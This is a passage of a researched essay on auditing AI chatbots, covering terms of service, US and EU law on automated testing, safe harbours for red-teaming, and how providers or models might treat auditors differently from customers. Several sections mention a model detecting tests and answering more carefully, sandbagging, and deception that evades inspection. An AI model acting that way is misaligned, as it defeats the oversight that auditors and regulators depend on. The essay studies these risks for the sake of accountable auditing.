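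The paper also reports, under the heading "Ground Truth", that 21.1% of the annotated sites had hidden information. But its accuracy figures imply that the human annotators found hidden information on about 45% of them, so the 21.1% appears to be the agent's count, not the annotators'.

A judge's errors can also create a false difference between two services. Suppose both give harmful answers 8.2% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. If its specificity is 0.95 for the first service but 0.90 for the second, perhaps because the second's answers are longer and contain more warnings, it will flag about 12% of the first service's answers and 17% of the second's. The auditor would report a gap of nearly five percentage points that doesn't exist. To avoid this, the auditor needs to have people label a random sample of each service's answers, including ones the judge did not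 flag, and correct each service's rate separately.

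## Do terms of service and the law permit automated audits?

Whether an automated audit is permitted depends mainly on how its requests reach the service. Asking ordinary questions through an API usually complies with the provider's terms, but running a scripted browser on a chatbot's website usually breaks them, because OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid automated use of their consumer products. In the United States, breaking those terms is rarely a crime, but the provider can close the auditor's accounts and occasionally sues.

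### What the terms forbid

Companies write separate terms for consumers and developers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT for individuals, forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit access "through automated or non-human means, whether through a bot, script, or otherwise", unless the user has an API key or explicit permission. Using a scripted browser or AI agent to collect answers, even slowly, breaches both rules, but a research assistant may copy the answers by hand without breaching either.

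Developer terms are more permissive because APIs are designed for automated requests. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* do not ban such requests. The main restrictions are that customers may not build a competing product or "reverse engineer or duplicate" the service.

| Subject | OpenAI, consumer | OpenAI, API and business | Anthropic, consumer | Anthropic, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated collection | Banned | Only "as permitted through the Services" | Banned without an API key or permission | Allowed |
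| Rate limits and defences | No circumvention | No circumvention | No bypassing of protective measures | Not in the list of restrictions |
| Identity | Accurate, complete registration | No API keys bought from third parties | Correct, current details; adults only | Customer must help to verify identity and use |
| Training rival models on the answers | Banned | Banned, with exceptions | Banned | Banned without approval |
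| Safety testing | Banned if "unsolicited" | Banned if "unsolicited" | Not mentioned in these terms | Not mentioned in these terms |

The second column relies partly on a 2025 copy of OpenAI's Services Agreement. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, this agreement covers ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Business as well as the APIs. Two auditors using the same website can therefore be under different contracts if they have different types of account. In the benchmark study by Wang and colleagues, the five ChatGPT Enterprise accounts came under the Services Agreement, whose rule on extraction is vague, while the three Claude Pro accounts came under consumer terms that ban scripts outright.

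OpenAI and Anthropic have separate consumer terms for European users, but these contain the same bans on automation, according to ConductAtlas's copy of OpenAI's terms and the text Anthropic publishes.

Google's rule on automation is narrower. Its May 2024 general terms forbid automated access that ignores machine-readable instructions on its pages, such as a robots.txt file listing pages that programs should avoid. They also forbid adversarial prompting outside Google's own testing programmes.

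Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists holding several accounts as forbidden conduct. The purpose of the accounts matters more. Using three accounts to check whether one gets unusual treatment, while keeping each within its limits, is easier to defend than using them to send three times the permitted number of questions. Registering with a false birth date breaches the rules on accurate registration. An auditor who wants to know how a chatbot treats a 75-year-old could avoid that breach by mentioning the age in the question, but would then be testing the response to a stated age rather than to the age on the account.

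It is also unclear whether auditors may run tests to identify the model. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, including models and systems. Comparing answers from August and October seems unlikely to count as such an attempt, but trying to extract the hidden system prompt might.

### Is an audit "unsolicited safety testing"?

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The ban on safety testing may be the broadest restriction, because it applies to API users too. The policies don't define safety testing. They also allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", but only "within these boundaries" and in a passage about training competing models. The permission may mean only that benchmarking doesn't count as training a competing model.

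A test of school maths is clearly benchmarking. The Canadian audit by Steel and colleagues, which asked chatbots for content that encourages self-harm, is hard to describe as anything except safety testing. The warfarin question falls between the two. It tests medical knowledge, but a wrong answer could injure someone, and an auditor might publish the result as a safety finding. It would be reasonable for an auditor to ask OpenAI how it classifies such an audit before collecting the answers.

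OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case. Under its policy, these may require written terms and apply only to the approved partner and use. An exception could protect an auditor from losing an account halfway through an audit, but this arrangement also lets the company decide which audits take place.

Auditors who reach a model through an intermediary are also subject to the intermediary's rules. OpenRouter, the gateway that Steel and colleagues used, requires prior approval for adversarial testing, according to its documentation page *Red Teaming*. Testers without approval risk bans by individual providers or from the whole platform. OpenAI now also requires platforms that give third parties direct access to its models to get its approval. An auditor who uses an unapproved reseller may therefore face contractual problems as well as uncertainty about which model they are testing.

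The training rules matter to auditors who publish or sell their data. OpenAI forbids supplying its models' output, including scores and rankings, as training material for substitutes, even if the output came from an evaluation. This rule allows an auditor to use GPT-4o as an LLM judge, but not to pass its scores to another developer as training feedback for a rival model.

### Closed accounts and contract claims

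Losing the account is the most likely penalty, and the company can impose it without going to court. OpenAI may suspend or close an account if it determines that the user broke its terms, and the user can appeal to its support team. If OpenAI was wrong, its terms generally cap its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid over the previous year, which would not replace the data an audit missed while the account was closed.

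Anthropic can end an API customer's contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. It can suspend access sooner if it reasonably believes the customer broke its usage rules. ConductAtlas reports that a revision of Anthropic's usage policy, effective 12 November 2026, added warnings to the possible responses to violations. A warning would be much less damaging to an audit than a sudden suspension.

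In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who studied political advertising. They had collected data through a browser extension that volunteers installed. Facebook cited its privacy obligations under a Federal Trade Commission order, but the commission replied that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

A company can also sue for breach of contract. It would normally have to show its losses, which might be small for a slow audit. If each answer cost one cent to produce, the roughly 51,000 website answers in the study by Wang and colleagues would have cost three companies about $510 in total. Legal fees could be far higher. Anthropic's consumer terms require users who breach them to cover its losses and reasonable legal fees. OpenAI's consumer terms impose a similar duty only on businesses and organisations,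 which might include universities, and only for claims by third parties.

The published findings could cause the company a larger loss. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "reputational harms". Read literally, that could include publishing an accurate but embarrassing audit.

In 2024, a US court dismissed X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped posts for reports on hate speech. X sought millions of dollars for lost advertising under contract and computer-access law, and did not allege defamation. The judge found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. The decision is encouraging for auditors, but it doesn't stop a company from claiming the direct cost of automated collection or asking a court to end it.

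### Did a court allow researchers to break the terms?

The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access one has. Companies can also sue under it, usually if they lost at least $5,000 in a year. Auditors face a dispute over whether someone who breaks a website's terms still has authorisation.

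Morosini and colleagues, who ran AI agents on X, state that a 2018 court decision "allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms of service for research purposes". They link to the opinion in *Sandvig v. Barr*, but that opinion dates from 2020 and its ruling is narrower than they describe.

Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper described the five audit designs, was the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit that he and other researchers filed against the US government in 2016. Some of them planned to create fictitious accounts on hiring websites to test for discrimination, and they feared prosecution. In March 2018, the judge let part of the case, then called *Sandvig v. Sessions*, continue, but the decision did not authorize any audits.

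In March 2020, the same judge ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. This meant the planned research was not criminal, so he dismissed the case as moot. He did not decide whether the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers such audits.

The ruling interprets the criminal law the same way for a professor, a shopper and a commercial scraper, with no exception for research. It comes from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it. The judge noted that breaking terms could still have consequences in civil law. X could have closed the agents' accounts or brought a contract claim however the court had interpreted the Act. Morosini and colleagues also worked closely with a law clinic, which gives their audit a better legal basis than the summary in their footnote does.

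### What the higher courts left open

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. A police officer had used his valid password to look up a licence plate in a police database for money, which his department forbade. The court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because the database was a part of the computer system that he was entitled to use, whatever his purpose.

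This helps auditors who use their own accounts for purposes a company dislikes. But the court expressly left open whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, can make part of a computer off limits, or whether a contract can too. It also had no reason to decide what happens when someone gets a password by giving a false name or birth date.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the data company hiQ had scraped public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this probably did not count as access "without authorization", because anyone could read the pages without a password. The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it judged how likely hiQ was to succeed.

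hiQ lost the rest of the dispute. Later in 2022, the trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's terms by scraping and by using fake profiles, and hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. The settlement also accepted that LinkedIn could establish liability under the Act for access to password-protected pages through fake accounts. A settlement does not bind other courts, but it shows why quoting only the appeals court's decision would mislead an auditor.

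The appeals court's reasoning best fits audits that query chatbots without logging in, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did with ChatGPT and Gemini. But LinkedIn's profiles already existed on public pages, while a chatbot uses the company's computers to write a new answer to every question. A court could decide that this difference matters or treat the chatbot like any other open website.

A Justice Department policy from May 2022 reduces the risk of federal prosecution. Under the policy, prosecutors should not bring charges merely because someone broke a public website's terms, and should not charge people for good-faith security research. The department can change the policy, and companies can still sue.

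### AI agents and Amazon v. Perplexity

The risk rises if the company tells a particular auditor to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided in 2016, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking the terms did not by itself violate the Act, but that continuing to access Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter did. Power had its users' permission to enter their Facebook accounts, but it also needed Facebook's permission.

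AI agents raise the same question. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction because Amazon was likely to show that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold later that month while it considered Perplexity's challenge. Neither order was a final decision on the law.

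An auditor's agent might send 200 questions from an account the auditor owns, whereas Comet is a commercial product that enters many customers' accounts. But the judge's reasoning depended on the service being password-protected and its owner having refused permission, not on how much shopping the agent did. An auditor who receives such a refusal should stop the collection and get legal advice. Switching to another account or internet address would make the case look much more like *Power Ventures*.

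### Copyright and anti-circumvention claims

Saving a chatbot's answers is unlikely to create a serious copyright problem in the United States, where text written entirely by a machine has no copyright. OpenAI also assigns users whatever rights it has in their answers. Anthropic does the same, but only if users comply with its terms, so an auditor who used a forbidden script might not receive those rights. But an answer can contain somebody else's work, such as a long passage from a news article, so publishing thousands of complete answers could reproduce many such passages.

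Getting past a technical barrier can also violate Section 1201 of US copyright law, which forbids circumventing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, even if no unlawful copying follows. Google sued SerpApi, which collects and sells Google's search results, under this section in December 2025. It alleged that SerpApi had evaded SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated queries. If courts accept that theory, an auditor whose program disguises its browser to evade bot detection could face a similar claim, although a chatbot company would have to identify the copyrighted work that its barrier protected.

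Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 that would cover testing AI systems for bias and other harms. The office declined to recommend one in October 2024. It found too little evidence that section 1201 was preventing the research, since many of the obstacles came from companies' terms and account suspensions. The decision left auditors without an express exemption, but it did not establish that prompting a chatbot in unusual ways is illegal.

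### A right of access in the European Union

Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public on their services, in real time where technically possible. US federal law has no equivalent. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request no more than they need. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or children. Researchers outside universities can qualify, including those at non-profit organisations.

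The European Commission enforced this right in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from independently collecting its public data, including by scraping. Under the decision, a platform that imposes such a ban may be breaking EU law, whereas a US court would normally first ask whether the researcher had broken the contract.

The right applies only to services that the Commission has designated, which are online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, and at the start of 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. Some designated services include chatbots or other AI features, such as Grok's public replies on X and AI Overviews in Google Search.

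Even after a designation, Article 40(12) might not cover audits of chatbots. It was written for posts, videos and similar material that anyone can already see. A chatbot's answer to a question about warfarin does not exist until someone asks, and then only that person sees it. The Commission might accept that such answers are publicly accessible because anyone can request them. A company could reply that the law gives researchers a right to collect public data, but no right to open 50 accounts or make its servers produce 100,000 new answers. The wording of the law fits the company's reading better, though the law's purpose favours the researchers.

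Article 40(4) provides a second route, in which national regulators can approve researchers for access to data that is not public, such as a platform's internal records. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Researchers could use this access to answer questions that no outside test can, if the data they receive are accurate.

The United Kingdom offers researchers less legal support. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent safety researchers, but the Act itself gives researchers no access. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised, with no general defence for research. An auditor in London therefore has reason to be more careful than one in Brussels about continuing after a company objects.

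### The proposal for a safe harbour

An auditor with a strong legal defence can still lose access to their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies commit to protecting good-faith research from both legal action and account suspension.

The legal safe harbour would be a company's promise not to sue researchers who followed rules such as protecting privacy and disclosing flaws responsibly. The technical safe harbour would be a promise not to suspend their accounts for this work. Since a company can't easily tell researchers from attackers by their prompts, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could screen applicants. Researchers who lost an account would get an explanation and a fair appeal.

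The model for protecting AI researchers came from security research, where many software companies already promise not to take legal action against people who look for weaknesses and report them properly. AI companies made fewer such promises, especially for flaws like bias that are not security weaknesses. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the paper, reports that none of seven leading developers offered researchers comprehensive protection.

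Independent screening is the most important part of the proposal. A company that chooses its own testers can exclude those it expects to be critical, but if nobody screens testers, anyone caught attacking a service can claim to have been doing research. Having an outside body approve the plan before testing begins would solve much of both problems, although that body would need funding and could become slow.

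Companies have since adopted parts of the idea, though they mostly still choose the testers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a programme in which OpenAI selects outside experts and decides what access they get. Anthropic's revised usage policy includes a verification programme for cybersecurity research that could serve either defence or attack, according to ConductAtlas. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can choose to apply to their own systems.

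The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the original proposal. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the models or publishing results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or use their findings as a threat.

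This commitment is substantial, but it covers only evaluators whom the company has accepted under its published criteria, and only models that pose systemic risks. A doctoral student who opens three ordinary accounts to study dialect bias would not obviously be covered. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing illustrates the distinction, since it does not apply to auditors the company has invited.

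### Why companies set limits

Server load is a weak reason to block a careful audit, although it is a common reason for limiting automation. Wang and colleagues sent the three companies' websites an average of about 640 questions a day. They cite reports that ChatGPT's users alone send billions of prompts a day, so the audit accounted for fewer than one in a million of the prompts the companies received. A badly written program that retried every failure immediately could cause more trouble, and hundreds of auditors together might add a noticeable load. Rate limits can deal with both problems without a complete ban on automation.

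Preventing others from copying models is a better reason to restrict automated access. A developer can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, a method known as distillation. OpenAI argues that this can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

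That comes to about 670 exchanges per account. Wang and colleagues collected about 4,600 website answers per account, so a detector that looked only at volume per account would have rated their accounts more suspicious than the average distillation account, although their total was more than 300 times smaller. It is hard for the company to tell audits from distillation, and letting auditors register in advance would address that problem more precisely than a ban.

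Privacy is a stronger objection to scraping social networks than to auditing chatbots. hiQ collected information about real people who had not agreed to it, whereas an auditor using invented personas mostly collects answers to their own questions. Privacy is still a risk if the audit tries to make a chatbot disclose facts about real people or publishes conversations donated by users.

Fraud prevention is harder to dismiss, because test accounts with invented names resemble the accounts that criminals create. A company that allowed all such accounts because some might belong to researchers would make fraud easier. This risk supports screening researchers, and it is also a reason for auditors to use their real names when they aren't testing the effect of a user's identity.

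### How auditors justify their methods

Wang and colleagues said they were justified in automating the websites because they limited the number of requests, involved no real users, and collected no sensitive or private data. They acknowledged that terms of service may restrict browser automation even for research, and released their program with guidance to limit request rates and comply with applicable terms and laws. Anyone who follows that guidance strictly can't run the program on Claude's consumer website without Anthropic's permission.

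Morosini and colleagues relied on legal advice, an exception from their institution's ethics board, and the fact that their agents never wrote posts, which they argued kept the effect on other people small. Ethics boards mainly protect human participants, so they may give little scrutiny to an audit that has none. The board's exception doesn't mean that the terms allow the work or that the agents won't disturb other users.

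These precautions don't amount to permission from the company, but they reduce the harm, which matters ethically and would probably affect what a court awarded. The stronger ethical argument for auditing without permission is that some wrongs can't be found openly. Housing testers in the 1970s pretended to be looking for a home because a landlord who knew about the test would have behaved differently. US law accepted the practice, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held that a tester who received false information about available homes could sue.

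A chatbot auditor can make the same argument, with one legal difference. The auditor has to accept the tested company's terms to create an account, whereas the housing tester could walk into an office and ask without agreeing to any.

The argument also has to fit the audit. An auditor needs concealment to learn whether a chatbot treats older users worse, but needs it much less to test school maths, because the company could hardly prepare better answers for one account without improving the product. The auditor can first check whether an API, a smaller sample or manual collection would answer the question just as well, and automate the website only if none of them would.

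Recruiting real users avoids invented accounts but creates privacy risks. In 2017, Bodo and colleagues described Robin, a browser tool that recorded how websites personalised what volunteers saw. The project needed an informed-consent process, a list of approved websites and a form for justifying additions to that list, because a browser can reveal a person's health, politics and private messages. Test accounts may be less realistic and more likely to breach the terms, but they put far less personal information at risk.

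### When the auditor is a competitor

The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation that tests most of these justifications. Hundreds of contractors working on a Meta project created accounts for invented users under 18. They sent prompts and images to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI and recorded the replies in spreadsheets. One round, completed in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. The project was still active in April 2026.

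WIRED examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more were about eating disorders, and at least 239 involved sex or romance. One was written as if by a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy pills. A regulator or a children's charity would also have good reason to ask these questions.

Meta called the work responsible and standard in the industry, and said it does not train its models on such comparisons. Training on the answers would breach the rules against building rival models. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, disputed that a long project using accounts disguised as children was standard. She called it a "governance gray zone" in which safety could become a cover for anticompetitive conduct.

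The three companies had not approved the tests, and The Next Web reports that all of them prohibit this kind of testing. The contractors appear to have done much of the work by hand, so the bans on scripts may not have applied. Giving false ages and trying to defeat safeguards more clearly breached the terms. Two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED thought the material did not amount to soliciting child sexual abuse material or illegal obscenity. But some contractors feared they might generate or store such material, which is illegal to possess in many countries, even for research.

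Terms of service treat Meta's contractors and an independent charity in much the same way, since both would be running unsolicited safety tests. But a charity that published its questions, methods and results would let parents compare the products and let the companies dispute the findings. Meta competes with the companies it tested and did not tell them about the work, which the public learned of from journalists. Article 40(12) excludes researchers with commercial interests from access, and a safe harbour could do the same. It could also require publication, which would exclude a secret comparison of rivals even if the questions were good.

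## Could a company answer auditors differently from its customers?

A company could give auditors better answers if it can tell which requests are theirs. It might recognize an auditor who registers with a university email address, connects from a university network, sends questions at regular intervals all night, or copies the wording of a published benchmark. Suppose a chatbot gives the bleeding warning in 92% of its answers to the auditor but only 75% of its answers to customers. The auditor would report 92% and couldn't detect the difference from the saved answers.

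Special treatment is deliberate if staff write a rule for it, such as one that sends certain accounts to a stronger model. But auditors can also get better answers without anyone intending it. A researcher on a paid plan may get a better model than a patient on the free one, and a fresh test account has no old chats that could worsen the model's answers. An auditor who finds such a difference has learned something about the product but hasn't shown that the company cheated.

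The model itself might also detect a test. A neat question with four lettered options looks like an exam, and a model could answer it more carefully than a patient's hurried message. Hiding the auditor's identity would not prevent this, because the question would still look like a test.

### Precedents outside chatbots

Volkswagen is the best-known case of a company deliberately treating testers differently from customers. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure,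 according to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working with a non-profit organisation, first raised questions about the cars' emissions, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Regulators investigated and demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted cheating in September 2015. It later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

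Uber used a tool called Greyball against city officials. Fortune (2017) reports that in Portland, Oregon, the company blocked 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to government officials, and denied 29 ride requests by the city's enforcement officers. According to Gizmodo's summary of reporting by The New York Times, Uber identified officials by flagging users who repeatedly opened and closed the app in areas where investigators might be working, and by tracing credit cards. It also looked up the device numbers of the cheapest phones in local shops, because officials on small budgets often bought those. Uber acknowledged the tool and said it would stop using it to target regulators.

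Meta changed what regulators could find in its Ad Library without having to identify who was searching. Japanese regulators had been using the Ad Library, a public database, to look for scam advertisements. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reports, from internal documents, that Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find the scams, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted what they found. According to one document, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta later compiled keyword lists for other countries too.

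Meta replied that this was not misleading, because it removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions did protect some users, but the regulators were using their searches as a sample of all advertisements, and Meta had cleaned up that sample more thoroughly than the rest. A chatbot company could do something similar by correcting its answers to an audit's published questions but not to closely related ones.

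No comparable case involving a commercial chatbot is publicly known. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) lists real incidents as obstacles to trustworthy audits, but all of them concern social media. The lack of known chatbot cases is only mildly reassuring, because an outsider would struggle to notice that a company was treating auditors differently. Volkswagen had been selling the affected cars in the United States since 2008 when its deception was discovered.

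### Checking official answers against public ones

*On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) examines when an auditor could expose a company that falsifies its answers. It considers a regulator who can query an official API, where the company knows who is asking and may lie, and can also scrape the public website while posing as an ordinary user.

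The regulator also needs to know how the two sources should relate. The paper calls this knowledge a proxy and writes it as a probability:

φ(A, B) = P(A | B)

A stands for the API's answers and B for the data scraped from the website. If A is too improbable given B, the regulator treats the two as inconsistent.

A proxy is perfect if the scraped data determine exactly what the API should return, for instance because the API is a more convenient way to download the same pages. Any mismatch then means that the API gave a false answer. But in that case the regulator could have done the whole audit by scraping, given enough requests. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that, in general, if the regulator needs the API for information that isn't on the website, the regulator can't fully verify the API's answers.

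A regulator can save effort by using an API even when it could do without one, as a simulation in the paper shows. An invented video platform pays a third of its 1,000 creators ten cents per view and the others one cent. The rule is that the more popular creator should earn more in over 80% of pairs that differ in popularity. The true figure is 77.6%, so the platform breaks the rule, but it can appear to comply by understating the earnings of a fifth of the better-paid creators. With about 200 requests, the regulator got good results by using 46% of them on the API alone and the rest to compare the API with the website. It detected at least one false answer 96% of the time, with a 10% margin of error on the audit itself.

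### Why a mismatch proves less for a chatbot

The method depends on the scraped data being genuine. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call this assumption essential, because an auditor who sees only manipulated data has no chance of detecting the manipulation. A chatbot company that recognises scripted browsers could treat the auditor well on the website too. The two sources would then agree, so their agreement does not prove that the company is honest.

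Disagreement between a company's API and its website doesn't prove dishonesty either. In the simulation, both sources describe the same payments, so if they differ, at least one is false. But a developer API isn't guaranteed to reproduce the website's answers. The benchmark study by Wang and colleagues showed that the two ordinarily differ, and no proxy for a chatbot is close to perfect.

In that study, the API did better in nearly all the significant comparisons. This could happen if a company favoured the API because benchmark testers use it, but also if the website had a stricter filter or the two ran different versions of the model. Nothing in the study points to favouritism. Wang and colleagues sent all their requests from one network, which kept the network from affecting the comparison but would have made their accounts easier to link.

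Comparing accounts on the same website would be a more direct test. An auditor could set up twenty accounts and give ten of them, chosen at random, a university email address and network so that they are easy to recognise. If these accounts received the bleeding warning in 95% of answers and the others in 85%, about 140 independent answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would need more if answers from the same account tended to be similar. A clear difference would show that the service responds to something about the recognisable accounts, although the reason might be harmless, such as a special plan for universities.

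### How few answers a company would have to change

Small changes can be enough to pass an audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues consider audits that compare how often two groups get a favourable result. To hide an unacceptable gap, a company must change at least this many answers:

m = (gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

Suppose an auditor asks 200 questions in standard English and 200 in a minoritised dialect. The chatbot gives the warning in 90% of the first set and 80% of the second, and the auditor allows a gap of up to 5 points. The company could pass by changing 10 of the 400 answers.

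The auditor can plant control questions whose genuine answers are already known, perhaps because volunteers asked them earlier. If the company changes m of n answers, the probability that it alters at least one of k controls is:

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

Here q is the probability that the company can't distinguish a control from the other questions. If q is 1, the auditor would catch the company in the example about 40% of the time with 20 controls and about 92% with 100. A real chatbot's answer to a control can also change by chance, so the auditor would have to ask each control repeatedly.

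They propose hiding the audit in a larger set of questions. The company answers all of them, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor retrieve the relevant answers without revealing which ones they are. If the 400 questions were hidden among 4,000, half in each dialect, the company would have to change roughly 100 answers instead of 10. An auditor without the company's cooperation could imitate this by mixing in ordinary questions, but at 50 questions an hour the work would take 80 hours instead of eight. The extra questions also don't help if the company gives the auditor's account a better model for everything.

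### Changing the model after the audit

A company might answer the auditor honestly and change its model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the new model must give the same answers as the old one to every audit question, because the auditor could repeat the questions. It then examines how much the company could change its other answers.

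This depends on the model's capacity, meaning the variety of answer patterns it can learn. A very simple model can't change its answer to one question without changing many others, so an auditor can choose questions that limit how differently the company can answer its customers. A model that can fit any pattern of answers can change one answer without changing the rest. The paper proves that for these models, no method of choosing questions beats picking them at random. Experiments with common types of model for tabular data support the link between capacity and the difficulty of auditing.

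The proof covers models that give yes-or-no decisions about two groups of people. Chatbots are much more complex, but the reasoning probably carries over, because a large language model could learn the right answers to 200 known questions and still answer similar ones badly. An auditor should therefore keep some questions secret and draw new ones at random for each audit. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues hope to persuade regulators that auditors need more than the ability to ask questions from outside.

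### What Meta and TikTok give researchers

Researchers have checked social media platforms' official data against what users see. EU law entitles some researchers to platforms' public data, which Meta and TikTok provide mainly through research APIs. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested how complete the API data is. They ran one test account on Instagram during the 2024 US election campaign and one on TikTok during the 2025 German campaign. They saved more than 4,000 posts, then looked for the same posts through the research APIs.

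The APIs gave access to about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For those posts, they provided only 17% of the data fields on TikTok and 42% on Instagram. The missing fields included what appeared to be labels for fact-checks and for posts whose reach the platform had reduced.

Most of the missing posts can be explained without deception. By early March 2025, only 77% of the TikTok posts were still online, close to the share that the API returned. Among political posts the share was 54%, so research based on the API would underrepresent the political material that users saw. For Instagram, the 50% appears to reflect Meta's old cutoff for full access, since it matches the share of posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta had lowered the cutoff to 1,000 before the researchers queried the API and has since lowered it to 100, which would exclude only 2.5%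 of the posts.

The study used one account per platform, both following politics, so these percentages may not apply to other feeds. They still show how official data can mislead without containing anything false. The study also shows how a good proxy makes the comparison easier. TikTok uses the same video number on its website and in its API, so the researchers could look up each post directly. Meta uses different identifiers, so they had to match posts by searching and check doubtful cases by hand.

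### Hidden accounts, donated answers and inspection

Undisclosed test accounts are the cheapest protection, and they let the auditor control the questions and settings. They work against a company that recognises auditors by name, but they are hard to keep hidden. Greyball shows that a cheap phone or a payment card can reveal who is behind an account, and browser automation also leaves traces. A company that detects a program still has to guess whether it belongs to an auditor, a spammer or a competitor. Registering with false details may also breach the terms of service.

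Real users can donate answers they have already received. The company can't know in advance who will take part, so it would have to treat everyone well to be safe. Donations also contain questions that people really asked, which a model is less likely to treat as a test. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) starts from links that users donated and checks whether the API can find each video, which can expose gaps in official data.

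Donated answers are imperfect evidence. Volunteers may not resemble other customers, and they may leave out embarrassing chats. Bekavac and Mayer point out that material collected after the fact can miss posts that someone has since deleted, and the same would apply to deleted chats. The auditor must also protect the volunteers' privacy. Each person's question, account and chat history differ, so their answers are hard to compare with those from a test account. Asking 500 volunteers to put one prepared question to the chatbot in a temporary chat would solve many of these problems, but the auditor would have to recruit 500 people.

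Inspection inside the company can answer questions that neither method can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of inspection for leading AI developers. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Access and duration | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | API access to several model versions and some internal information, for weeks or a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
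| 2 | Partial access to the systems, internal documents and staff interviews, for months | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment and undisclosed systems |
| 3 | Full access to the models and continuous monitoring, for years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous verification, including the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

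Even a level 1 inspection would not rule out special treatment, because the inspectors largely accept the company's statements. At level 2, they would develop statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They would also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026, but the two levels above that were not yet feasible.

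Inspectors can also miss choices that leave no trace in the final model. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) notes that access to training data and code would reveal whether a developer had edited a model by hand, which querying the model from outside could not. But if the developer trained many models and showed inspectors only the one that looked best, retraining that model from the same code and data would not expose the selection. Requiring the developer to register its plan in advance could help.

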